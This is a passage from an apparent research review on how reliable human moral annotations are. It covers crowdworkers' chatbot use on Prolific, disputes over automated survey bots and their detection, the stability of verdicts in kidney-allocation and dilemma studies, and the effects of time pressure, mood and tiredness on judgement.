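| Zhang, Xu and Alvero, in TechRound | About 800 Prolific users | Asked them | Nearly a third of people, ever |
| Sehgal and colleagues, survey | 2,500 Prolific workers | Asked directly or with a list experiment | 11% or 14% of people, ever |
| Veselovsky and colleagues | 161 Prolific workers | Text classifier, on a task that invites AI use | 33–35% of summaries |
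| Asher and colleagues | 928 Prolific participants | Keystroke records | About 9% of people, in one study each |
| Sehgal and colleagues, chat histories | 408 Prolific workers who use ChatGPT weekly | Matched chats with work records | 68% of people, ever; 1.0% of submissions |
| Gordon and colleagues | 5,200 respondents on ten platforms | Detector for fully automated respondents | 11–16% on Mechanical Turk, at most 1% elsewhere |

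Estimates from a single laboratory can be higher still. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) reports obvious signs of AI in up to 45 percent of submissions, including one from a supposed participant who wrote "I don't experience confusion in the same way humans do". Researchers who get data like these are more likely to write about them, so such figures are a poor guide to the average study. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 155 researchers. Of the 100 who had collected free-text answers from crowdworkers, 44 said they had seen AI-generated ones, judging mostly by writing style and unusual speed. Nine of the 155 admitted using AI to fill in parts of the survey.

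### Chat histories matched with work records

Sehgal and colleagues had better evidence than a detector could provide, because 767 Prolific workers had donated their ChatGPT histories for an earlier study. In the summer of 2026, the researchers invited these workers back and asked for their Prolific records, without telling them that the earlier donation was the reason for the invitation. Of the 425 who agreed, 408 had usable records, covering 712,930 submissions between December 2022 and February 2026.

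The researchers found 12,564 submissions in which the worker had sent ChatGPT at least one message between starting and finishing the task. Many of these messages had nothing to do with the task, so the researchers used a language model to classify whether ChatGPT had supplied any part of the response that the worker was supposed to give. Help with understanding the instructions did not count. The model classified 7,100 submissions as affected, or 1.0 percent of the total. A human labeled 100 of the 12,564 submissions and agreed with the model on 88. Even if the model was wrong about every submission it cleared, the share would rise only to 1.8 percent.

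Although 68 percent of these workers had used ChatGPT on a study, only 1 percent of submissions were affected. Both figures can be true because a single use is enough to put someone in the 68 percent, and the average worker had about 1,750 submissions. If every worker had a 1 in 1,500 chance of using ChatGPT on each submission, about 69 percent of those with 1,750 submissions would have used it at least once.

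Actual use was much more concentrated. The 21 heaviest users, 5 percent of the sample, accounted for 64 percent of affected submissions, or about 217 each. The other 258 or so who had ever used ChatGPT averaged about ten. Without those 21, the share of affected submissions drops to 0.4 percent. Use was also brief. Two in five affected submissions involved a single exchange, and in the rest the messages typically spanned less than a third of the time spent on the task.

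The same arithmetic casts some doubt on the survey answers. About 63 percent of workers in a follow-up to the survey used ChatGPT weekly. If 68 percent of those had used it on a study, at least 43 percent of all workers would have too, three times what the list experiment found. The true figure is probably lower, because the donors were experienced workers who had had many chances to use it. Some of the other workers may have forgotten asking a chatbot a quick question two years earlier, or not thought of it as help.

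In 55 percent of affected submissions, ChatGPT supplied content for a subjective or personal answer, a category that includes evaluations and annotation. Sehgal and colleagues do not report how many unaffected submissions were subjective, so this figure does not show that workers use ChatGPT more for subjective questions. About half of affected submissions involved choosing an option, giving a rating or entering some other short fixed answer. Prolific's own AI detector does not cover such answers, because it checks only open-ended text.

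Researchers approved payment for 99.6 percent of affected submissions and 99.7 percent of the others. They also paid the worker in all 60 cases with a payment decision where the worker had pasted instructions prohibiting AI into ChatGPT.

The main gap is that Sehgal and colleagues did not see the workers' conversations with other AI services, which three quarters of them used at least monthly. On the other hand, the study included only weekly ChatGPT users, who presumably rely on it more than the average Prolific worker. Sehgal and colleagues could not tell which of these matters more. The figure also covers only one platform, which has a good reputation.

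### The dispute over fully automated respondents

Donated histories come from real people, so they reveal little about accounts that software runs from start to finish. Sean Westwood, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, built such a program and showed in *PNAS* in 2025 that it could answer surveys like a human and avoid detection. It also faked hesitations and typing errors. In the paper, he called the threat to online surveys potentially existential. In Dartmouth's *Sean Westwood Wins PNAS Prize for AI Polling Study* (2026), he calls for platforms to verify that participants are real people.

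In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) object that Westwood conflated three things: people who get help from a chatbot, a program that fills in a survey when someone gives it the link, and a program that maintains a panel account by itself. Westwood demonstrated the second, but the third is harder because the program needs a credible history and must not resemble other fake accounts. Rothschild and colleagues also complain that he withheld his code, and that his follow-up with Samuel Frederick, which put AI assistance at 4.4 percent, did not include the questionnaire or the analysis. *PNAS* rejected their letter.

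Gordon and colleagues' study supports the critics. Outside Mechanical Turk, their detector flagged at most 1 percent of respondents. Those respondents answered badly, like the crude scripts that have been a problem in surveys for decades. In contrast, the AI agents that the researchers themselves ran through the survey outperformed humans on nearly all measures.

But Prolific built the detector and funded the study. Gordon and another author work there, and a third used to advise the company, according to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*. Westwood declined an invitation to take part, citing Prolific's financial stake, and pointed out that outsiders cannot test the detector. Prolific also sells protection against the problem. In *The AI agent debate in online research* (Bradley, 2026), the company's chief executive cites the study and promotes a guarantee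 that refunds customers twice the cost of any response from an AI agent.

In validation, the detector correctly classified 125 surveys completed by AI and 124 completed by humans. That is a good result, but a detector that misses 2 percent of AI-completed surveys would get 125 out of 125 about 8 percent of the time. More importantly, the 125 surveys came from only five agents, including one of Prolific's own but not Westwood's. Westwood and Prolific have withheld the agent and the detector from each other, so neither can test the other's system.

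Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) found higher rates in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*. On seven platforms, between 6 percent (Prolific) and 41 percent of respondents failed their tests for AI, compared with 2.4 percent of people they had verified in person. If Prolific's human members fail as often as the people tested in person, and every AI agent fails, agents make up about 4 percent of respondents there. The share would be lower if distracted people at home fail more often, as they probably do, and higher if some agents pass.

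Westwood agrees with Gordon and Litman more about the current problems than about future ones. He told the Association for Psychological Science that the most common fraud is probably still people rushing through surveys for the money, and Gordon and Litman regard human carelessness and fraud as a larger problem than machine-written answers. Westwood suggests that researchers may have to return to student samples and recruitment by postal address. Students are real people, but in the 2023 comparison they remembered a video less well than Prolific's members did.

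### Consequences for moral labels

The labels in ETHICS and Social Chemistry 101 date from 2020, before ChatGPT existed, so careless clicking is a more plausible problem there than machine-generated answers. Newer projects are exposed to both. Their annotators mostly click on a verdict or a rating, and neither keystroke records nor text detectors can show whether the annotators made those choices themselves.

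The effect of copying chatbot answers depends on how many annotators do it. Suppose people divide evenly on a case and a popular chatbot always calls the act acceptable. If 1 percent of annotators copy the chatbot, the share of "acceptable" verdicts rises from 50 to 50.5 percent, too small a change to notice. If a third copy it, as in the summarizing task, the share rises to 67 percent. Two random annotators then agree 56 percent of the time instead of 50, so the data would seem better. A larger panel would not correct the bias, because the copied answers all shift the result in the same direction.

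A low average rate of machine-written answers is also less reassuring for a small team. Social Chemistry 101 had 137 workers and a single judge for most rules. If one worker on a project like that gave every case to a chatbot, there would usually be no other judge to outvote her. But a manager who found her could fix the problem by redoing less than 1 percent of the data.

An annotator can use a chatbot without moving further from the ideal judge. In the invented kidney case, Ana might have asked a chatbot whether kidney failure in a heavy drinker is always caused by drinking, learned that it isn't, and chosen differently. Her verdict would have been better informed and still her own. If she had instead asked which patient should get the kidney and copied the answer, her label would have recorded the chatbot's view, good or bad, rather than hers.

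None of these studies measured AI use on moral cases separately. People might consult a chatbot less often about a moral case than about a scientific abstract, because giving an opinion takes little effort. They might also consult it more often, because hard moral cases are uncomfortable to decide. The studies also cover open panels, not the contractors whom AI companies hire directly. They did not compare the moral verdicts of people who passed attention checks with those of people who failed, so it is unclear how much screening would change the labels.

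## Repeated questioning and the stability of verdicts

An annotator who passes every attention check may still judge the same case differently on different days. Researchers can test for this by showing her the case again. If she reverses her verdict without having learned anything new, she has fallen short of an ideal judge, and researchers can tell this without knowing which verdict is mistaken.

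Asking the same person twice also removes an explanation that is always available when two people disagree. In the invented kidney case, Ben chose patient A and David chose patient B because they have different values. Different values could not explain the disagreement if Ben himself chose A one day and B the next. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, add that an onlooker can sometimes settle a dispute between two people by trusting the more competent one, but not when both verdicts come from the same person.

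### Response stability

Response stability is the share of a person's repeated verdicts on one case that match their most common verdict. Someone who sees the same two patients ten times and picks patient A eight times is 80 percent stable. This person was wrong twice if A has the stronger claim and eight times if B does. So unless the two patients have equal claims, at least 20 percent of the answers were wrong.

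Many studies ask a question only twice and report how often the two answers differ. This rate is higher than the rate at which the same person gives their less common answer. Suppose a person chooses A 80 percent of the time and B 20 percent of the time, and each choice is independent. Their two answers will differ if they choose A and then B, or B and then A, which happens 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32 percent of the time.

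*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a result from outside ethics that happens to match this figure. Ten annotators chose which of two AI responses they would rather receive, then chose again three days later without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response in 68 percent of 75 comparisons, the rate expected of people who are each 80 percent stable. The researchers then tested their models only on comparisons where the annotator had called one response "much better".

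With two options, stability cannot fall below 50 percent, but someone who answers by flipping a coin will usually score higher because most sets of ten flips split unevenly. Asking fewer times makes people look more stable, since coin flipping averages 62 percent over ten answers and 66 percent over six.

### Kidney choices over two weeks

In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024), Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues recruited 30 people on Prolific for one study and 82 for another. Participants chose which of two fictional patients should get the only available kidney. They judged 60 pairs per session, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. The smaller study described each patient's expected gain in life, dependent children, past drinking and serious crimes. The larger one kept the expected gain in life but replaced the other features with elderly dependents, time on the waiting list,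 ability to work after the transplant, and weight.

Six pairs appeared in every session, once per session in the smaller study and twice in the larger one. To make them harder to recognize, the researchers shuffled the order of the features and which patient was on the left. Three pairs were easy, and three were meant to divide people. In one hard pair, patient A would gain 25 years of life to B's 20, had one more elderly dependent, and had a healthier weight. B had waited seven years to A's five and would be able to work 30 hours a week rather than 10. Participants chose A 63 percent of the time.

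Boerstler and colleagues analyzed the people who gave at least half of the 600 requested answers, 19 in the smaller study and 52 in the larger one. On the easy pairs, stability was at least 99 percent. On the hard pairs in the larger study, it averaged 86 to 88 percent. Only one of the pairs meant to be hard in the smaller study divided people, and its stability was 90 percent. The abstract gives the share of changed answers on controversial pairs as 10 to 18 percent, but the detailed results support a range of 10 to 14 percent.

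Individual participants' stability on the hard pairs ranged from 50 to 100 percent, and only 5 of the 52 participants in the larger study answered each of the six pairs the same way every time. For a pair with average stability of 86.4 percent, two answers from the same participant would differ 23.5 percent of the time if everyone were equally stable. Stability varied between participants, with a standard deviation of about 14 points, which lowers the figure to about 20 percent.

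Few of the changes look like input errors. In the larger study, a window showed participants which patient they were about to give the kidney to and let them go back, which they did in fewer than 2 percent of trials, even on the hard pairs.

Haste doesn't explain the changes either. On each hard pair in the larger study, participants took longer over answers that departed from their usual choice. For one pair, the unusual answers took an average of 13.7 seconds and the usual ones 9.1 seconds. Stability was no higher when only answers that took at least nine seconds were counted. Boerstler and colleagues had already excluded any session in which someone gave the kidney to a patient whose life the transplant would shorten.

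The best explanation they found is that people waver when the two patients seem about equally deserving. They estimated how much weight each participant gave to each feature, using the Bradley-Terry model:

ln(P(A) / P(B)) = Σ βⱼ(Aⱼ − Bⱼ)

Here P(A) and P(B) are the chances that the participant picks each patient, Aⱼ and Bⱼ are the patients' values on feature j, and βⱼ is the weight she gives that feature. The right-hand side is A's lead over B under her weights. If the lead is zero, she is equally likely to pick either patient, and if it is 1.39, she picks A four times out of five. On the hard pairs, people with a larger gap between the two patients' scores gave more stable answers, with a correlation of 0.43.

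Someone who thinks two patients have equal claims is not necessarily making a mistake when she picks A one day and B the next, since an ideal judge might also see a tie. But the form had no button for a tie, so the person's label would record a preference she doesn't have. Boerstler and colleagues point out that her choice would still matter to the patients.

The researchers also trained a separate model on all 60 choices from each session of each participant, then had it predict a choice for every possible pair of patients. In the larger study, two models of the same person agreed on 80 percent of pairs on average, and models of different people agreed on 73 percent. Some of the disagreement arises because each model had only 60 choices to learn from. When the researchers simulated a chooser who followed a fixed rule perfectly, models trained on different sessions still agreed on only 89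 percent of pairs.

The gap of about nine points between real people and the simulated chooser is evidence that people changed how they decided or applied their rule unevenly. There is weaker evidence that people agree with themselves only slightly more than with strangers. The models for comparing different people were trained on all of each person's sessions, up to 600 choices, while the models for comparing a person with herself were trained on 60 choices each. Models trained on less data tend to disagree more, so the comparison probably understates how much people agree with themselves.

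### Harder trade-offs and shifting rules

In *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), Keswani, Cousins and colleagues ran a larger version with eight features per patient and up to five sessions, usually about two days apart. They analyzed responses from 404 people who completed at least three sessions. Six pairs of patients appeared twice in every session, ranging from the easiest, where seven of the eight features favored one patient, to the hardest, where the features split four to four.

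On average, people changed their answer 6 to 20 percent of the time, depending on the pair, and more often when the trade-offs were harder. The researchers again found that close calls were less stable. This time they estimated each person's weights only from pairs that were not repeated, so the same inconsistent answers could not affect both the weights and the measure of stability.

People whose choices depended on more features were also less stable. Someone who always gives the kidney to the patient with more dependents will be perfectly stable on every pair where the numbers differ, but will have ignored the other seven features. Firth's ideal judge would take all eight into account. A project that kept only its most stable annotators could therefore favor those who consider the least. The importance that stable participants said they gave each feature matched their choices less closely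 than it did for unstable participants, so the stable ones may not have realized how little they considered.

Some people's decision rules also drifted. Keswani and colleagues fitted a model to each person's answers in each session and found that models of the same person agreed less the further apart the sessions were, although the correlation was weak (−0.12). The 147 people with the most stable answers and rules tended to rely more on their favorite feature as the sessions went on. Another 153, whose answers and rules were both unstable, kept using many features and changing how much each one counted.

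The researchers then trained three kinds of AI model to predict people's choices. Error rates were 5 to 16 percentage points higher for the 153 unstable people than for the 147 stable ones. Some of this gap is unavoidable, because someone who gives the same answer to a pair 80 percent of the time will contradict even the best fixed prediction one time in five. But for three of the four training sessions tested, prediction errors for the unstable people also grew over time. This suggests that their judgments drifted, since noise alone would have made predictions equally bad at every later date.

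### Dilemmas and moral questionnaires

Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong gave 288 people six sacrificial dilemmas, in which harming one person would save several others. In one, poisonous gas is about to kill five workers, and a bystander can divert it into a room with one worker. In another, a surgeon can kill a healthy patient and use the organs to save five people. Participants rated on a seven-point scale whether the character should take the harmful action. About a week later, they rated the same dilemmas again with the characters' names changed.

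On average, 14 percent of verdicts moved from one side of the midpoint to the other, ranging from 8 percent in the surgeon case to 20 percent in the gas case. These reversals were large, covering 3.6 of a possible 6 points on average. They were also spread across many participants, as a little over half reversed at least one verdict, and most of those reversed only one or two.

In one dataset, reversals were about as common for ordinary moral opinions as for dilemmas like these, which are difficult by design. *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time* (Rehren, 2020) analysed these published data from 127 people who had answered a moral questionnaire three times. The questionnaire contained statements such as "People should not do things that are disgusting, even if no one is harmed".

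| Study | What people judged | People | Time between sessions | How often answers changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boerstler and colleagues, larger study | Hard kidney pairs | 52 | Usually a day | 12–14% differed from the person's usual answer |
| Keswani and colleagues | Easy and hard kidney pairs | 404 | About two days | 6–20% differed from the person's usual answer |
| Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong | Sacrificial dilemmas | 288 | 6–8 days | 14% reversed |
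| Rehren, using published data | Moral statements | 127 | 2.5 years, then 1 year | 13–20% reversed, then 10–15% |
| *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* | AI responses, not moral cases | 10 | 3 days | 32% did not favor the same response |

If people changed their verdicts mostly because they had learned something, we would expect many more reversals over two and a half years than over a week. The similar rates suggest that much of the variation occurs from day to day. This evidence is weak because the questionnaire and the dilemmas went to different people, and Rehren found no sign that the questionnaire study had screened out careless answers, as his own study had.

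### Telling error from learning

A changed verdict may be an improvement. In the interviews for *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), four people changed their minds, while reasoning, about whether some feature of a kidney patient mattered. Two of them changed their minds about dependents when the interviewer asked for their reasons. Another came to see working hours as a sign of how well the patient would live after the transplant. Treating such changes as noise would discard the more considered verdict.

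One way to tell random variation from a well-reasoned change of mind is to ask a third time. If someone's answers are independent draws and her second differs from her first, her third will match the first half the time, however stable she is overall, because A followed by B is exactly as likely as B followed by A. If she changed her mind for a good reason, she should usually stick with the second answer.

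Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong brought back 241 of their participants for a third session. People who had already reversed their verdict on a dilemma had about five times higher odds of reversing it again between the second and third sessions than people who had not. The researchers took this as evidence that most changes did not come from reasons, since reasoned changes should last.

That conclusion may be too strong. Only about 12 percent of all verdicts reversed between the second and third sessions. By a rough calculation, odds five times higher would mean that people took back about a third of their earlier reversals. This is more than we would expect if every change were reasoned, but less than the half we would expect if the verdicts were independent draws. The figure of half is also rough, because participants could move to the midpoint or remember their earlier answers. Some of the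 changes may well have been lasting changes of mind.

Two other tests gave little support to the idea that people changed their verdicts through reasoning. People who scored higher on a measure of open-mindedness were no more likely to change their verdicts. The 16 percent of participants who said that thinking or talking about the dilemmas had changed their minds accounted for only about 19 percent of the reversals, though people are often wrong about why they changed their minds. Rehren acknowledged that his tests could have supported reasoned change but could not rule it out, since someone might reflect after each session and change her mind twice.

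A better test, which Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong suggest, would give some participants arguments against their verdicts between sessions and see whether they change their verdicts more than the other participants do. This would show whether arguments move people, but bad arguments can persuade people too. Researchers could also ask participants for their reasons in each session. If an annotator switches to patient B and explains that she had overlooked B's longer wait, we have some grounds to prefer her later verdict. If she gives the same reason both times but picks different patients, a slip is more likely.

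Even a clear trend is hard to interpret without people's reasons. Keswani and colleagues note that the people who came to rely on fewer features may have worked out what they cared about, or may have grown tired and started taking shortcuts. Their later verdicts deserve more trust in the first case and less in the second.

### A second look at matched cases

*Fallible but improvable* (2026) tested whether people can correct their own inconsistencies. In the study, 1,313 people used a six-point scale to rate five pairs of cases that the researchers considered morally equivalent. A pair might describe the same policy once in terms of lives saved and once in terms of lives lost. People gave the two cases different ratings 62 percent of the time. They then judged all the cases again in one of three settings.

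The inconsistency score adds up the differences between a person's two ratings across the five pairs, so it runs from 0 to 25.

| Setting for the second look | Average score before and after | Average reduction per person | Inconsistent pairs fully resolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases on separate screens | 5.11 → 3.68 | 23% | 38% |
| Both cases on one screen | 5.10 → 2.98 | 38% | 52% |
| Own earlier ratings and a question about consistency, then both cases on one screen | 5.26 → 2.82 | 48% | 51% |

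Showing the two cases together clearly helped, but the extra benefit of asking people to check their own consistency is less certain. The reduction was 38 percent without the question and 48 percent with it, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.069). The question also did not increase the share of pairs that people fully resolved. The extra benefit looks even smaller when the reductions are calculated from the group averages, which gives 42 and 46 percent.

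Some inconsistent pairs would have become consistent by chance, so the last column overstates how much people corrected. But chance alone would not lower a whole group's average score, because other pairs would become less consistent.

Many people who admitted an inconsistency did not fix it, and others fixed one without admitting it. In two experiments with 814 and 1,623 people in the United Kingdom, Luptakova, Galizzi and colleagues (2025), in *Do people better recognize inconsistencies in others’ moral judgments than their own?*, found that participants recognized inconsistency more readily in other people's judgments than in their own. A project might therefore do better to show annotators related cases side by side than to ask whether they have been consistent.

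Unlike exact repetition, this method requires someone to decide first that two cases are morally equivalent, which is itself a moral judgment. If an annotator thinks that breaking a promise to a child is worse than breaking one to an adult, a designer who considers them equivalent will count her as inconsistent. Putting the cases side by side also makes the purpose of the test easier to guess, so some people may match their ratings just to look consistent. And a person can remove an inconsistency by changing the better of her two verdicts.

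### Dropout and stable mistakes

Studies that question people repeatedly lose many of their participants. In the larger of the two studies by Boerstler and colleagues, only 29 of 82 people answered every question, and in the smaller one 17 of 30 did. Of the 1,410 participants in Keswani and colleagues' study, 404 gave usable answers in at least three sessions, and 132 in all five. Those who stay are probably more careful than those who leave, so the average annotator may be less stable than these results suggest. Participants may also remember a case and repeat their earlier answer without reconsidering it, which would make them look more stable than they are.

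The kidney studies also used members of the public with nothing at stake and followed them for only days. The verdicts of doctors or patients might be more or less stable. Moral philosophers may not do much better, since in some experiments the order in which they read cases affected their verdicts too.

A larger study with less dropout would still miss any mistake a person makes every time. In the invented kidney case, Ana wrongly believes that B ruined his kidneys by drinking. If she saw the case ten times and made no slips, she would choose A every time and be 100 percent stable. If someone told her after the fifth session that B has an inherited disease, she would choose B in the remaining five, and her stability would drop to 50 percent even though her verdicts had improved.

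## Experiments and work records on time pressure, tiredness and mood

People who reverse a verdict within a week may have been more rushed, more tired or in a worse mood the second time. Repeated questioning can't show which, because researchers don't control these conditions. Psychologists have therefore tried to create time pressure, mental load and particular moods in experiments and compare the resulting verdicts. Tiredness is harder to produce in a short experiment, so much of the evidence on it comes from the work records of people who judge cases for a living.

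### Hurry and mental load in sacrificial dilemmas

Tinghög, Andersson and colleagues (2016), in *Intuition and Moral Decision-Making*, gave four sacrificial dilemmas to 1,102 people in Sweden, Austria and the United States. In the switch dilemma, a runaway trolley will kill five workers unless someone diverts it onto a track with one worker. In the footbridge dilemma, the only way to stop the trolley is to push a large stranger in front of it. The other two involved diverting poisonous fumes from three hospital patients to one, and throwing an injured passenger out of an overloaded lifeboat. Half the participants had to answer each dilemma within 35 seconds, while the rest had to wait 35 seconds before answering.

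The utilitarian answer accepts harm to one person to save more people. The hurried group gave it 48.6 percent of the time, and the group that had to wait gave it 45.3 percent. This difference could be due to chance (p = 0.10).

In a separate experiment on mental load, 311 Swedish students judged the same dilemmas. Some first watched a silent interview while ignoring words on the screen, and many of these also kept a seven-digit number in mind as they judged. This group gave the utilitarian answer 46.0 percent of the time, compared with 50.7 percent for students with an easier task. If load affected the average at all, its effect was in the opposite direction from that of hurry.

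Both experiments tested the psychologist Joshua Greene's theory that people reject the sacrifice because of a quick emotional reaction, and accept it when slower reasoning about harms and benefits overrides that reaction. If so, time pressure and mental load should make people less likely to accept the sacrifice.

Rehren (2024), in *The effect of cognitive load, ego depletion, induction and time restriction*, pooled 68 studies of this prediction with 14,003 participants. Some studies imposed time limits or mental load. Others told people to think carefully or to trust their gut, or tried to wear them out through stress, lost sleep or a demanding task. Rehren measured the effects as g, the difference between two group averages in units of standard deviation. A g of 0.2 usually counts as small. The pooled estimate was 0.06 in the direction Greene predicted, with a 95 percent interval from 0.00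 to 0.12. An effect of 0.06 is about the difference between 50 and 53 percent of people giving the utilitarian answer.

Even this estimate is probably too high. Small studies that contradicted the theory were largely missing from the published literature, which suggests that researchers or journals did not publish them. When Rehren filled in the results that seemed to be missing, the estimate fell to −0.02. Another correction gave −0.11, but that method tends to overcorrect.

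Some of the attempts to hurry or distract people may have failed. Only about half of the results came from studies that checked whether the manipulation had worked. Where the check succeeded, the average effect was 0.11, before any correction for missing studies. Tinghög and colleagues ran their check in a separate session, using a puzzle about jellybeans with a limit of seven seconds. It showed that seven seconds makes people hasty, but this is weaker evidence about the 35 seconds allowed for the dilemmas. The switch dilemma is 113 words long, so someone who reads 240 words a minute finishes it in 28 seconds and has seven left to decide, and a fast reader would hardly have felt the limit.

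### Shifts that cancel out and answers that scatter

The averages also combine dilemmas on which hurry had different effects.

| Dilemma in the experiment by Tinghög and colleagues | Utilitarian answers within 35 seconds | Utilitarian answers after a 35-second wait |
|---|---|---|
| Switch | 66% | 59% |
| Footbridge | 25% | 15% |
| Hospital fumes | 59% | 55% |
| Lifeboat | 46% | 51% |

On the footbridge dilemma, the time limit must have changed the verdict of at least one person in ten, and chance is a very unlikely explanation (p < 0.001). Hurried people were more willing to push, contrary to Greene's theory. On the lifeboat dilemma, they were less willing to sacrifice the passenger, but the difference was close to what chance could produce. A project that took the majority label from each group would record opposite verdicts on the lifeboat dilemma.

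The effects in Rehren's data also varied widely. About 81 percent of the variation came from differences between results within the same study, beyond what chance would produce. We would expect this if time pressure and cognitive load affect some dilemmas differently from others, but it could also be partly because some studies included more than one kind of manipulation.

Comparing averages also would not show whether hurried people become more erratic without leaning either way. Suppose half of people accept a sacrifice when they have time to think, and a deadline makes one person in five click at random. Half still accept, so g is zero, but one verdict in ten differs from the one the same person would have given without the deadline.

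Random clicking pulls results toward 50 percent, so it should show up on lopsided cases. It could explain why acceptance on the footbridge dilemma rose from 15 to 25 percent, if 29 percent of hurried people clicked at random. But the same amount of random clicking would have lowered acceptance on the switch dilemma from 59 to about 56 percent, and it rose to 66. So random clicking can't be the whole explanation. Hurried people may also have misread the cases, and Rehren suggests that time pressure often reduces comprehension. Someone who skims the footbridge dilemma could miss the sentence saying that the stranger will die.

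Researchers could tell these explanations apart by giving people the same dilemmas twice under a deadline and asking what they remembered of each case. They could also check whether these people changed their answers more often than people who had plenty of time.

### Time limits in games and everyday choices

A short deadline did have a clear effect in an experiment that could distinguish careless from deserved punishment. Philippsen, Mieth and colleagues (2024), in *Time pressure and deliberation affect moral punishment*, had 206 people play a game with 20 partners, who were in fact computer programs. In each round, both players chose whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperated, each gained 10 cents. If only one cooperated, the defector gained 20 cents and the cooperator lost 10. The participant could then pay up to 5 cents to take ten times that amount from the partner. The hurried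 group had five seconds for each decision, and the others had no time limit.

The researchers assumed that people sometimes punish for no reason connected with what happened, at a rate b. They estimated b from rounds in which both players had cooperated and there was nothing to punish. The chance that a cooperator punishes a defector is then

P = m + (1 − m)b

where m is the rate of punishment that responds to the defection, which they call moral punishment. To take invented numbers, suppose a player punishes 55 percent of the partners who exploit her and 10 percent of those who cooperate with her. Then m is 0.5, because 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.55.

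Under time pressure, m fell and b rose. Hurried players who had defected were also more likely to punish partners who had cooperated. The effects were small but statistically clear, and an earlier study from the same group found a similar pattern under mental load. These results are easier to interpret than the dilemmas, because philosophers disagree about whether to push the stranger, but very few would defend fining someone for cooperating. We therefore have reason to think that hurried people judged worse here, not just differently.

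More time had mixed effects. In a second experiment, with 508 people, a 30-second pause for thought increased moral punishment, but it also increased punishment of defectors by players who had themselves defected. In a third, with 527 people, those told to consider fairness during the pause punished defectors more than those told to consider their own account balance.

In *The influence of self-relevance under time pressure on moral decision-making*, Zhang and Huang (2026) gave 150 people at a Chinese university 30 hypothetical everyday dilemmas about whether to drop an important task to help someone in trouble. People who had 3 seconds or 1.9 seconds to decide chose to help more often than people with no time limit. Each option was 20 or 30 words long, too many to read in 1.9 seconds, but one key always meant helping, so participants could answer without reading the options. The answers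 given under time limits may therefore reflect people's first impulse on reading about someone in trouble.

Both studies measured what people do or say they would do, whereas annotators usually judge someone else's conduct. The studies' short deadlines are still informative because annotators can also work quickly, as participants in the kidney experiments did.

### Disgust and amusement

People disagree about whether an ideal judge should be dispassionate, but even the strongest defenders of moral emotion would agree that feelings unrelated to the case should not affect the verdict. An annotator should not, for example, condemn a lie more harshly because the room smells bad.

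Many early experiments reported that people judged misdeeds more severely after exposure to something disgusting, such as a foul smell or a bitter drink. Other researchers could not repeat the result. Landy and Goodwin, in *Does Incidental Disgust Amplify Moral Judgment?* (2015), pooled 50 published and unpublished studies and found an average effect of d = 0.11, where d is nearly the same measure as g. If ratings on a seven-point scale have a standard deviation of 1.5, this is about a sixth of a point. The effect was strongest for tastes and smells. Correcting for missing studies reduced the overall estimate to −0.01. Landy and Goodwin regard even 0.11 as an upper bound, because many of the experiments had other flaws that could have produced a difference.

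There is less research on amusement. Piercarlo Valdesolo and David DeSteno showed people either a comedy clip or a documentary before the footbridge dilemma, and those who saw the comedy were more willing to push the stranger. Rehren discusses this study and one later experiment on mood, and concludes that neither clearly supports Greene's theory. He did not search systematically for mood experiments, so there may be others.

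Some psychologists believe that sadness makes people think more thoroughly and that happiness makes them rely on shortcuts. If they are right, a sad annotator could take in more of the facts than a cheerful one, and so be closer to Firth's judge in that respect, though further from him in another. A project that scheduled annotators by mood would have to decide which respect matters more.

The disgust experiments also leave out the emotions that moral cases produce. A bad smell may have little effect on verdicts while anger at a cruel father in the story has a large one. It is much harder to say whether that anger distorts the verdict, because the anger responds to something in the case.

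### Parole rulings in Israel

The best-known evidence on tired judges comes from Israeli parole boards. Shai Danziger, Jonathan Levav and Liora Avnaim-Pesso analyzed 1,112 rulings from boards that handled about 40 percent of the country's parole requests. A morning snack and lunch divided each day into three sessions. *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited* (Glöckner, 2016) reports that about 65 percent of rulings were favorable at the start of a session and almost none were by the end, and that the rate returned to about 65 percent after the break. Danziger and colleagues cautiously suggested that repeated decisions wore the judges out, so they chose the easier option of leaving the prisoner where he was.

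The effect was suspiciously large. Glöckner converts the fall to a standardized difference of 1.96, more than twice the usual threshold for a large effect. When 23 laboratories tested 2,142 participants to see whether a demanding task impairs performance on the next one, they found a standardized difference of 0.04.

Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard objected that the cases did not come up in random order. They interviewed people involved in the hearings, including a judge, and learned that prisoners without a lawyer usually went last in each session. These prisoners are less likely to get parole at any hour. Danziger and colleagues replied that the decline remained after they controlled for whether prisoners had a lawyer, but did not report whether it became less steep.

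Glöckner showed that the share of favorable rulings can decline over a session even if cases come in random order and the judge never tires. Favorable rulings took 7.4 minutes on average, compared with 5.2 for unfavorable ones. He simulated 10,000 cases in random order, of which 36 percent deserved parole, and drew each case's duration from a distribution with roughly the right average. The simulated judge decides every case correctly and works in sessions of 60 minutes. If the next case looks too long to finish in the time remaining, she takes her break and starts the next session with it.

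Suppose five minutes remain. Only 12 percent of the favorable cases are short enough to fit, compared with 46 percent of the unfavorable ones. Among the cases she can still hear, the favorable share is therefore

(0.36 × 0.12) / (0.36 × 0.12 + 0.64 × 0.46) = 0.13

or 13 percent, although it is 36 percent in the whole pile. The postponed cases go to the start of the next session. Nearly half of them are favorable, compared with 36 percent of the whole pile, so they raise the rate there. Late positions have another peculiarity. A session reaches its twelfth case only if the earlier cases were short, and short cases are mostly rejections.

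In the simulation, the favorable rate started at about 45 percent and fell nearly to zero. The judge needs only a rough sense of how long a case will take, which she might get from the thickness of the file, and doesn't need to know how it will turn out. Danziger and colleagues say that the judges did not know the details of the next case. But they also dropped the last 5 percent of cases in each session from their analysis. Glöckner found that if similar rulings have a slight tendency to follow each other, dropping those cases produces a decline of about 15 percentage points, even if the judge knows nothing about the next case.

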